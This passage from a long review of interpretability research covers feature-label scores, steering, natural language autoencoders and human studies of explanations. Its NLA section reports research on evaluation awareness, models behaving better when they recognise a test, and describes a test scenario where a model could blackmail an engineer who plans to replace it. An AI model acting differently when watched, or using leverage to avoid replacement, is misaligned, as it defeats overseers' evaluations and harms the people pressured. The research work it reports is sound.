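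Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar representations, so the ones furthest along any direction are likely to share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the representation space, so the topic changes with the dataset. A minority of patterns did persist, with certain words becoming steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction in more than one dataset. About 27% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% showed it in both.

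A detection score can't reveal the illusion if the test passages come from the same dataset as the examples behind the label. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own method is less prone to the illusion because it uses a varied collection of text, and the top examples for each neuron come from at least two parts of that collection. It also studies neurons that predict a particular next token, and their behaviour may be more consistent. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

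Bouchacourt and Brison tested this directly by applying labels from one medical collection to five others. The model judge's correlation fell from 0.44 to between 0.23 and 0.33, so the labels still partly applied. They were less reliable on the three collections with questions from a public forum than on one drawn from medical articles. However, they were about as unreliable on a nutrition collection, which was also drawn mostly from research papers, as on the forum questions.

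### Labels for untrained networks

A high score might also be unrelated to what a model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with their parameters replaced by random numbers. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B write and apply the labels, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

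In many settings, especially with larger models, labels for the random networks had AUROCs similar to those of labels for the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. Labels then scored close to chance.

The control helps to explain the result. A random network still gives the same word a similar representation each time, because it starts from the same embedding. An autoencoder can find a direction for that word, and a label such as "the word 'so'" describes it correctly. Heap and colleagues measured this with *entropy*, which is low when a feature's activation falls on only a few different tokens:

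H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from early layers to later ones, as we would expect if later features were more abstract. In random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

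Supporters of label scores can reply that the scores worked correctly. The random networks preserve some structure from their inputs, and the labels describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that earlier studies found a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues' scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones, and in a study of chess models, autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in the trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may differ because useful concepts in chess need not be rare, whereas most concepts in language are.

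The score is therefore a reasonable test of whether a label fits a feature, but poor evidence that training produced the feature, which is often what a researcher wants to know. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every set of scores with those from a random network.

### Features with gaps

A feature can also be inactive on text that seems to fit it. Jin and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" and "small" because more specific features activate on those words instead. This is called *absorption*. It reduces the number of active features, since one activates where two otherwise would, but it leaves arbitrary exceptions in the general feature.

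Detection rarely reveals such gaps, because random inactive passages seldom contain the exceptions. Testing the feature on new text written from the label can reveal them, but it can't show whether the feature has a gap or the label is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, ask it to write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new passages activate the feature. Adding an automatically generated label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

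The study tested 2,061 of an autoencoder's roughly one million features. Most were sensitive, and sensitivity correlated only weakly with the label score (0.24). Of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. Parkhamchuk and Payne incorrectly cite the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

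Tian and colleagues had people check whether the new passages were good imitations. Annotators compared each passage with several active examples, without knowing where it came from. They chose "indistinguishable" for 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature and 83% of real active passages, so most of the failures look like gaps in the features rather than bad imitations.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages exclude rare features and those that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text, which together made up 79% of the sample in the largest autoencoders. The excluded features could have higher or lower sensitivity.

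Even at six per cent, the errors matter if a reviewer draws conclusions from a feature not activating. If the bank's "new payee" feature did not activate for foreign accounts, an analyst would wrongly assume that the customer had paid a new foreign account before. The analyst could not detect this problem from a high detection score.

### Labels and steering

Researchers also use features to control a model's output, which they call *steering*. They add a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activations x at one layer:

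x′ = x + αmv

where m is a typical scale for the feature, such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength. A feature with the label "cake" should make the model write about cake.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models to test whether those with better label scores are also better for steering. They measured label quality by detection. To measure steering, they had a language model rate the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it included the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that ignored the concept scored zero.

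Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Among pairs without ties, the autoencoder with the better label score was also better for steering about 65% of the time, which is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing an autoencoder. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared for the least sparse.

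The main reply is that most features were never suitable for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that autoencoders steer well if researchers choose features by their effect on the output. Wang and colleagues built on this work by choosing the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score on three models, from 0.133 to 0.328, from 0.171 to 0.399 and from 0.142 to 0.289.

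After this selection, the tau between label scores and the improvement in steering was −0.07, not clearly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they measured each autoencoder's percentage improvement rather than its final steering score. An autoencoder that started well has less room to improve, so the correlation could vanish even if the autoencoders with better labels still steered best.

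One would also expect a weak link if the label describes only what activates a feature. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on words about cats but makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". Among features for which they had reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% had an output effect that differed in meaning from the input. They therefore write separate descriptions of the input, the output and the connection between them. Two researchers rated the descriptions of the connection for 40 features without seeing the model judge's scores, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those scores.

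## Descriptions written directly from a model's activations

A label describes one feature, but a language model's activation on a single token (the full list of numbers at one layer) usually combines many. To read the activation with a sparse autoencoder, a person has to interpret a list of active features, each with a label that may be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) to turn the whole activation into a few short paragraphs of English.

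The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. To demonstrate the method, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. The model's second line ended with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before it began the second line.

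### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

An NLA has the same two halves as any autoencoder, but its code is text. The *verbalizer* is a copy of the language model under study. It receives the activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* is another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads only z and computes an estimate ĥ(z) of the activation. Training minimises the loss

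L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

over many activations and the descriptions written from them. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. Training has three steps:

1. **Warm start.** Unmodified copies of the model write nonsense, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore reads pieces of text that stop at a random point, and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to compute the activation from the guess.
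2. **Describe.** The verbalizer writes its own descriptions of new activations, and each description earns a reward equal to minus its reconstruction error.
3. **Update.** Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from moving too far from its warm-start version.

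The researchers report progress as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L/V

where V is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read the messages that customers attach to payments, and the model's activations have two entries. A message to a new payee gives (1, 0) and a message to an old payee gives (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), so V is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the first message and (0.6, 0.8) for the second, the loss is 0.4 and the FVE is 0.2. If it returns (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), the loss falls to 0.08 and the FVE rises to 0.84.

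The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. This training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description can also be about 500 tokens long, so reading one for every token of a long transcript is impractical.

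### Why the loss does not require truth

In the bank example, the verbalizer could write "horse" for a new payee and "teapot" for an old one. The reconstructor would learn to return (1, 0) for "horse" and (0, 1) for "teapot", and the FVE would be 1. The loss depends only on whether the reconstructor can recover the activation, so the verbalizer can use any consistent code, even if the descriptions are false.

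The warm start and the penalty make this less likely, because the verbalizer begins with sensible English and loses reward for moving away from it. They seem to be necessary, since in some early runs without a warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE went up.

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French each had a small effect that did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove information. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar for a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A typical paraphrase by another language model moved the reconstruction only 2.1%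 as far as substituting the description of a different activation. Shuffling individual words moved it 15.2% as far.

These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but much weaker evidence against codes that depend on false content, because a faithful paraphrase preserves that content. For example, if a translator turned "horse" into "cheval", the reconstructor would still return (1, 0).

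*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that such codes can form. Dingeto trained small NLAs on texts built from templates, so the true content of every activation was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on some false statements. A second reconstructor, trained separately, revealed the codes. It depended on true statements about as much as the original did, but much less on the coded ones (0.08 to 0.23, compared with 0.53 to 0.89 for the original). These systems are far simpler than the NLAs for Claude, which may or may not have such codes.

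### Recovering known facts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions become more informative during training. They chose five tasks where they knew a fact the activation should contain, and had a language model answer questions from the description alone. Scores rose for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

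They then edited the description from the rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers used the difference between those activations to steer the model. With enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The method worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, but it connects the description to something the model uses when it writes.

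The question-answering scores are harder to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that similar methods can pass existing benchmarks without access to the model's internals. A high score therefore shows that a description contains information about the text, which the reader usually already has.

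### Testing claims about evaluation awareness

NLAs would be most useful for finding things that a model represents but does not write down, such as *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

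Nobody can look up what the model really believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker, and checked whether the descriptions changed with them. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the 50 descriptions. If any one of them referred to a test, the whole transcript counted as aware. The researchers made three comparisons:

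- **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the rate at 26% for a well-known set of coding problems, 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, and under 1% for ordinary conversations.
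- **Steering.** The researchers compared activations on a prompt about being in a test with activations on a matched prompt, and used the difference as a steering direction. Adding it raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble real requests. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

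This is a sensible way to test a claim when there are no known correct answers to check it against, and three separate manipulations are more convincing than one. But each one also changes how much information about tests the activation contains. A description could reflect that information even if the model had drawn no conclusion about its situation. For example, the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness of a test. That phrase could mean the model knew it was in a test, or only that the text resembled a familiar set of problems.

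The percentages also depend heavily on the rule that one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of the transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The rates can also be too low. In the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, partly because 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside such remarks did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

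### Confabulated details

NLA descriptions often contain *confabulations*, which are specific claims that are false. One description of the carrot poem quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes another example, in which the source text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a singer whose stage name is Jonn Hart. The NLA correctly described a passage about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

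Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another Claude model to split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into claims and check each against the source text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, but only 28% of claims about named people, places and things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. A description of a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, might name a king of that dynasty whom the passage doesn't mention.

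The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But repetition is only partial evidence, because the same verbalizer produced all ten descriptions from similar activations and could easily make the same mistake several times.

Some of the missing details may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and found that they recovered the general topic about three times as accurately as specific facts. The verbalizer still has to write a fluent description, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists a language model's prior expectations among the possible sources of invented details. If the activation encodes only that a passage concerns a singer's real name, the verbalizer might fill in a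 plausible one.

The open models' NLAs confabulate more. Lek and colleagues used a language model to check four NLAs that Anthropic had released, and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. This measure may be too harsh, since a correct statement about what the model plans to write next could count as unsupported. But much of the content is plainly wrong, as the singer's three names show.

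It is less clear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant while writing quality steadily declined. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as FVE rose. An index combining the two had correlations with FVE of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. FVE can therefore improve while accuracy gets worse. The correlations do not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated.

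### Using the reconstruction to check a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, as expected, deleting a false claim from a description harmed the reconstruction less on average than deleting a true one. However, the effect was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was false.

Dingeto tested the idea on 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA, changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, the method detected a topic that the activation was known to contain only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be about 7%.

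In Denamganaï's test, the reconstructor distinguished a description of the right activation from descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model change a single claim in each description, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor picked the original over the altered version only 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%), so it may have done no better than chance. On average, changes of this kind increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

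Denamganaï interprets this as a failure to distinguish true claims from false ones. But the experiment relied on the assumption that the original descriptions were true, and Lek and colleagues found that the source text did not support 92.6% of the released Qwen NLA's claims. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, in which case there would be no reason to expect either to give a lower reconstruction error. Either way, a low reconstruction error does not show that any particular sentence is true.

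### Reading for themes

Anthropic's researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims, giving more weight to what recurs across tokens, and confirming important findings with other methods.

The researchers followed this advice when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. The same thing happened in four transcripts with other languages. This led the researchers to suspect that the model had trained on data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such data.

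In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. A separate method, which estimates how much individual sparse features affect an output, supported this.

Both are good examples of a description producing a hypothesis that somebody could check. But they are selected successes, so they don't show how often a theme doesn't lead to a useful hypothesis. The 64% accuracy was measured on themes of the source text, which a reader can see without an NLA. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about a model's plans or beliefs, which are the main reason to use an NLA.

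Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether NLAs help to predict a model's behaviour. Several of them also worked on the original NLA. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that defines a function with inputs named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only one of 30. An AI predictor saw the original transcript and a proposed change like this one, and estimated whether it would alter the model's behaviour.

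Predictors that also had access to an NLA did no better than those with only the transcript. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies. Activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and sparse autoencoders did not help either. The descriptions did influence the predictions, but they helped in some cases and misled the predictor or left out what mattered in others, with no net benefit. They usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but for changes that did alter the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time.

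The training objective may explain this. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* reports an experiment in which each description was given an extra sentence stating that some influence had changed the model's answer. The reconstruction was no better than when the sentence stated the opposite, so training would not have rewarded the verbalizer for reporting the connection. But NLAs have helped AI agents audit a model with an implanted motive, so their value probably depends on the question being asked.

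### Starting from false descriptions

In the warm start, the verbalizer learns what a description looks like from Claude's guesses, so its later descriptions might reflect those guesses more than the activations. Denamganaï reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one NLA in the normal way and another from a warm start in which Claude deliberately wrote false statements about each text. A language model then judged whether each NLA's claims were true of the text, which Zhang and Turner call "plausible".

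| Warm start | Final FVE | Accurate claims before reinforcement learning | Accurate claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems have almost the same FVE, but 99.3% of the second system's claims are inaccurate, and the first makes accurate claims about ten times as often. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the second system but lowered the first system's accuracy by almost two thirds.

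One possible explanation is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. The false details may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn, as "horse" and "teapot" do.

Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess in the warm start, and reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because the sentence never changed, it gave no information about the activation, and it used up space in a description of limited length. Training therefore removes statements that carry no information, but it can keep false statements that are informative about the activation.

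The 7.6% figure should not be applied to larger models. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate, despite an FVE of only about 0.61. The experiment also used 20,000 documents where Anthropic's own version used 100,000, but the smaller dataset does not fully explain the low figure. Lek and colleagues, using a different judge, found support for 7.4% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Even without an exact accuracy rate, the comparison shows that a developer who looked only at FVE could not tell the two systems apart.

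### Attempts to reward true claims

The most direct repair is to add a fact-checking term to the reward:

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖² + λg

where g is the share of the names, numbers and similar specifics in the description that also appear in the source text, and λ sets its weight. In an informal trial on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, g rose from 0.12 to 0.42 over 800 training steps, and FVE stayed at about 0.42. This suggests that accuracy need not come at the expense of reconstruction. However, the check only matches strings. If a message says that Anna owes Jake money, a description in which Jake owes Anna money gets full marks. The check also can't reward a true statement about something that the model has not written.

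Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, but these were less successful. Both raised the score used in training without increasing the share of claims that passed the separate test. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the score counted.

Lek and colleagues' *Flow-NLA* gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. It can therefore reward information that the ordinary loss does not. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and that the description is "horizontal". The two remaining possibilities average to zero, so the best guess of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the description. But if the reconstructor also has a noisy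 copy that lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can use "horizontal" to choose (1, 0).

The table compares Flow-NLA with the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained in the ordinary way. Classification accuracy measures how well a language model could use the description to answer questions about the source.

| Model | Training | Classification accuracy | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description |
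|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The improvement is consistent and comes with little loss of classification accuracy. But most claims remain unsupported, and the new reward does not measure whether the text supports them either. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed to the improvement.

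Dingeto's own fix, RECAP, changes the model under study by adding simple predictors during training so that chosen facts stay easy to read from the activations. In the template texts, descriptions from new NLAs then gave those facts almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. In a real but very small language model, the verbalizer's descriptions got the facts right only 44% to 46% of the time, though a separate probe could read them reliably and so catch false claims about them. Developers would have to choose the facts in advance and retrain the model, which gives up much of the appeal of a method that can reveal something nobody thought to ask about.

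### The missing tests with people

As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure what human readers understand from NLA descriptions. In the original work, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This checked whether the grader recognises references to a test, not whether a reader forms a correct belief about the model. Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader, while Lek and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues used language models.

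Language models may be poor substitutes for human readers here. As a check, the experiment on influence planted a word in every description of a case where the influence had changed the answer, and in no others. Anyone who noticed the word could have scored perfectly, but the model judge missed it. People might do better at this and worse at spotting an invented name in a fluent paragraph. So far the evidence from readers consists of informal impressions. For example, *some observations about nla explanations* found that descriptions from open models mostly covered surface properties of the text. Karvonen and colleagues' prediction task would also work with people if half of them saw only the transcript and the other half saw the transcript with its descriptions.

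## Whether people notice wrong explanations and flawed features

A feature's label can be wrong, like "new payee" for a feature that responds to new phones. A label can also be accurate when the model should not be using the feature at all. Suppose the bank's analysts correctly label a feature "account opened at the Hillside branch", and the model uses the branch only because much of the fraud in its training data happened to involve it. An analyst has to compare a label with what the model does to catch the first problem, but has to judge what the model ought to use to object to the second. Researchers have mostly studied these two abilities separately.

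### Explanations that are partly wrong

Baer and colleagues measured how well people understand a model when its explanations are partly wrong. They showed 200 people a series of curves, each with a highlighted region, and asked whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. There was no real AI. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) 30 points long. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlighting to tell which one determined the class.

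For one group, the highlighting marked the extra peak or valley correctly. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the correct region by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, which gave their forward simulation score. Guessing would score about 50%. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

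| Correctness | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made no clear difference, and the results ruled out a further loss of 10 points or more.

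The averages don't show how much individual scores varied. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Partly wrong explanations apparently stopped people from working out the rule at all, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. This is a little surprising, because a highlight with 70% overlap still covers 21 of the 30 points. But participants had to discover the rule as well as apply it, and the misplaced part of each highlight gave them something irrelevant to explain. Each group's highlights were as faulty in training as in the test, so we can't tell whether participants failed to learn the rule or failed to apply it.

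People were poor at noticing that they had not understood. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and in the 55% group, 37% did, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. When the explanations were fully correct, people's ratings of them correlated with their own accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. A feeling of understanding was therefore informative only when the explanation was right, and readers usually don't know whether it is.

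People who predicted well also did not always name the right pattern. Of the 23 high scorers in the fully correct group, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned a pattern they couldn't put into words. Similarly, an analyst could make good decisions about payments but record the wrong reason for them.

The study tested highlighted regions of a time series, not explanations of latent features, so a highlight with 85% overlap isn't comparable to a label with 85% precision. The errors are also distributed differently. Each highlight in a group was off by the same amount, whereas the label "new payee" could be exactly right about most payments and completely wrong about a few. For feature explanations too, a higher correctness score probably need not bring a matching gain in comprehension, and readers' confidence is probably a poor check on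 an explanation. Since every group had some kind of highlighting, the study can't show whether a partly wrong explanation is worse than none.

### Accurate explanations of irrelevant features

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) studied whether people object when an explanation reveals that an AI uses something irrelevant. The researchers told 59 people that an AI had classified photographs of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not. To explain each decision, they showed five other images that supposedly activated the AI similarly. The AI presumably uses any property that all five share with the original photograph and ignores any that varies. There was again no real AI, so the researchers chose the images themselves.

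The person's distance from the tracks, direction and action varied, and all three matter for danger. The background also varied, but it does not affect danger. Participants did 128 trials and rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

| Property | Rating when the same in all images | Rating when varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
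| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

An AI that relies on the background may fail in other settings, so participants should give lower ratings when the background stays the same. Their ratings were instead 1.4 points higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. For 40 of the 59 participants (68%), the two ratings differed by less than five points. Another 14 preferred the same background, and five preferred varied backgrounds. All 59 participants had watched a video warning that concept images can be too similar, leaving it unclear whether the AI will recognise other images.

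When the person's distance from the tracks varied, participants preferred the same background, even though this combination suggests that the AI has learned a *shortcut*, an irrelevant property that happens to go with the right answer in its training data. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have wanted at least something to match. They also suggest that participants answered an easier question than whether the AI should be using the background. Participants may have asked whether the background matters for danger, decided that it doesn't, and ignored it.

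An earlier experiment by Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, had found a similar preference for close matches. In it, 33 people rated a simulated AI on 60 railway scenes, with five kinds of explanation:

| What the five images showed | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Same action and same relation to the tracks | 62.8 |
| Same relation to the tracks, various actions | 54.8 |
| Same relation to the tracks, one wrong action throughout | 56.6 |
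| Same action, various relations to the tracks | 39.9 |
| Only a surface match, such as red clothing | 31.9 |

Müller expected people to appreciate an AI that grouped walking, standing and sitting on the tracks together, since all three are dangerous, but they rated it no higher than an AI that consistently mistook walking for standing. Fewer than 40% of their descriptions of these two kinds of image set mentioned an action, so they may not have noticed the difference. But they sometimes complained that the images were too varied or matched too loosely, and nobody complained that a match was too precise.

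These two studies don't show that people can't recognise a flawed feature. The ratings covered the AI's whole performance and depended heavily on whether participants agreed with its decision. In Müller's experiment, the closest-matching images received an average rating of 90.8 when people agreed that a scene was dangerous and 40.7 when they disagreed. A participant could have noticed a repeated background but considered it a minor fault. Indifference to a wrong action is also partly reasonable, because a person on the tracks is in danger whether walking or standing. The repeated background is harder to excuse, but all the photographs came from one railway testing site, so participants might have blamed the image collection rather than the AI. Neither study asked them directly whether the AI was using an irrelevant property.

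### Flaws that stand out on their own

People are better at noticing a model's flaw when an explanation shows the flaw in isolation and they know what to look for. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations of the classifiers' predictions and said whether the border had affected each one.

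Concept relevance propagation starts at the model's output and works backwards, dividing the credit for a prediction among the units that contributed to it. Unit i in one layer receives from unit j in the next

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the credit that unit j has to share out, zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to it, and zⱼ is the total of all contributions. If unit j has a credit of 6 and two units contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. By letting the credit flow through only one feature, the researchers obtain a heatmap for that feature. They show it with example images in which the feature was especially important.

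With these explanations, people recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time when it was present and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time when it was absent. With Grad-CAM, the best of the four ordinary heatmap methods tested, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. People who used integrated gradients were close to chance in both cases, yet reported the highest confidence.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, set a harder test, in which 1,150 people had to discover for themselves what a classifier used. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied five images with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so knowing about dogs was little help. The researchers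 measured the *utility* of an explanation as

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

averaged over the three rounds. A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

Their study tested only heatmaps. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, later used the same test for explanations based on learned features. CRAFT cuts images into crops and records the activations A that they produce at one layer. It then finds two smaller tables of non-negative numbers, U and W, that minimise

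½‖A − UWᵀ‖²

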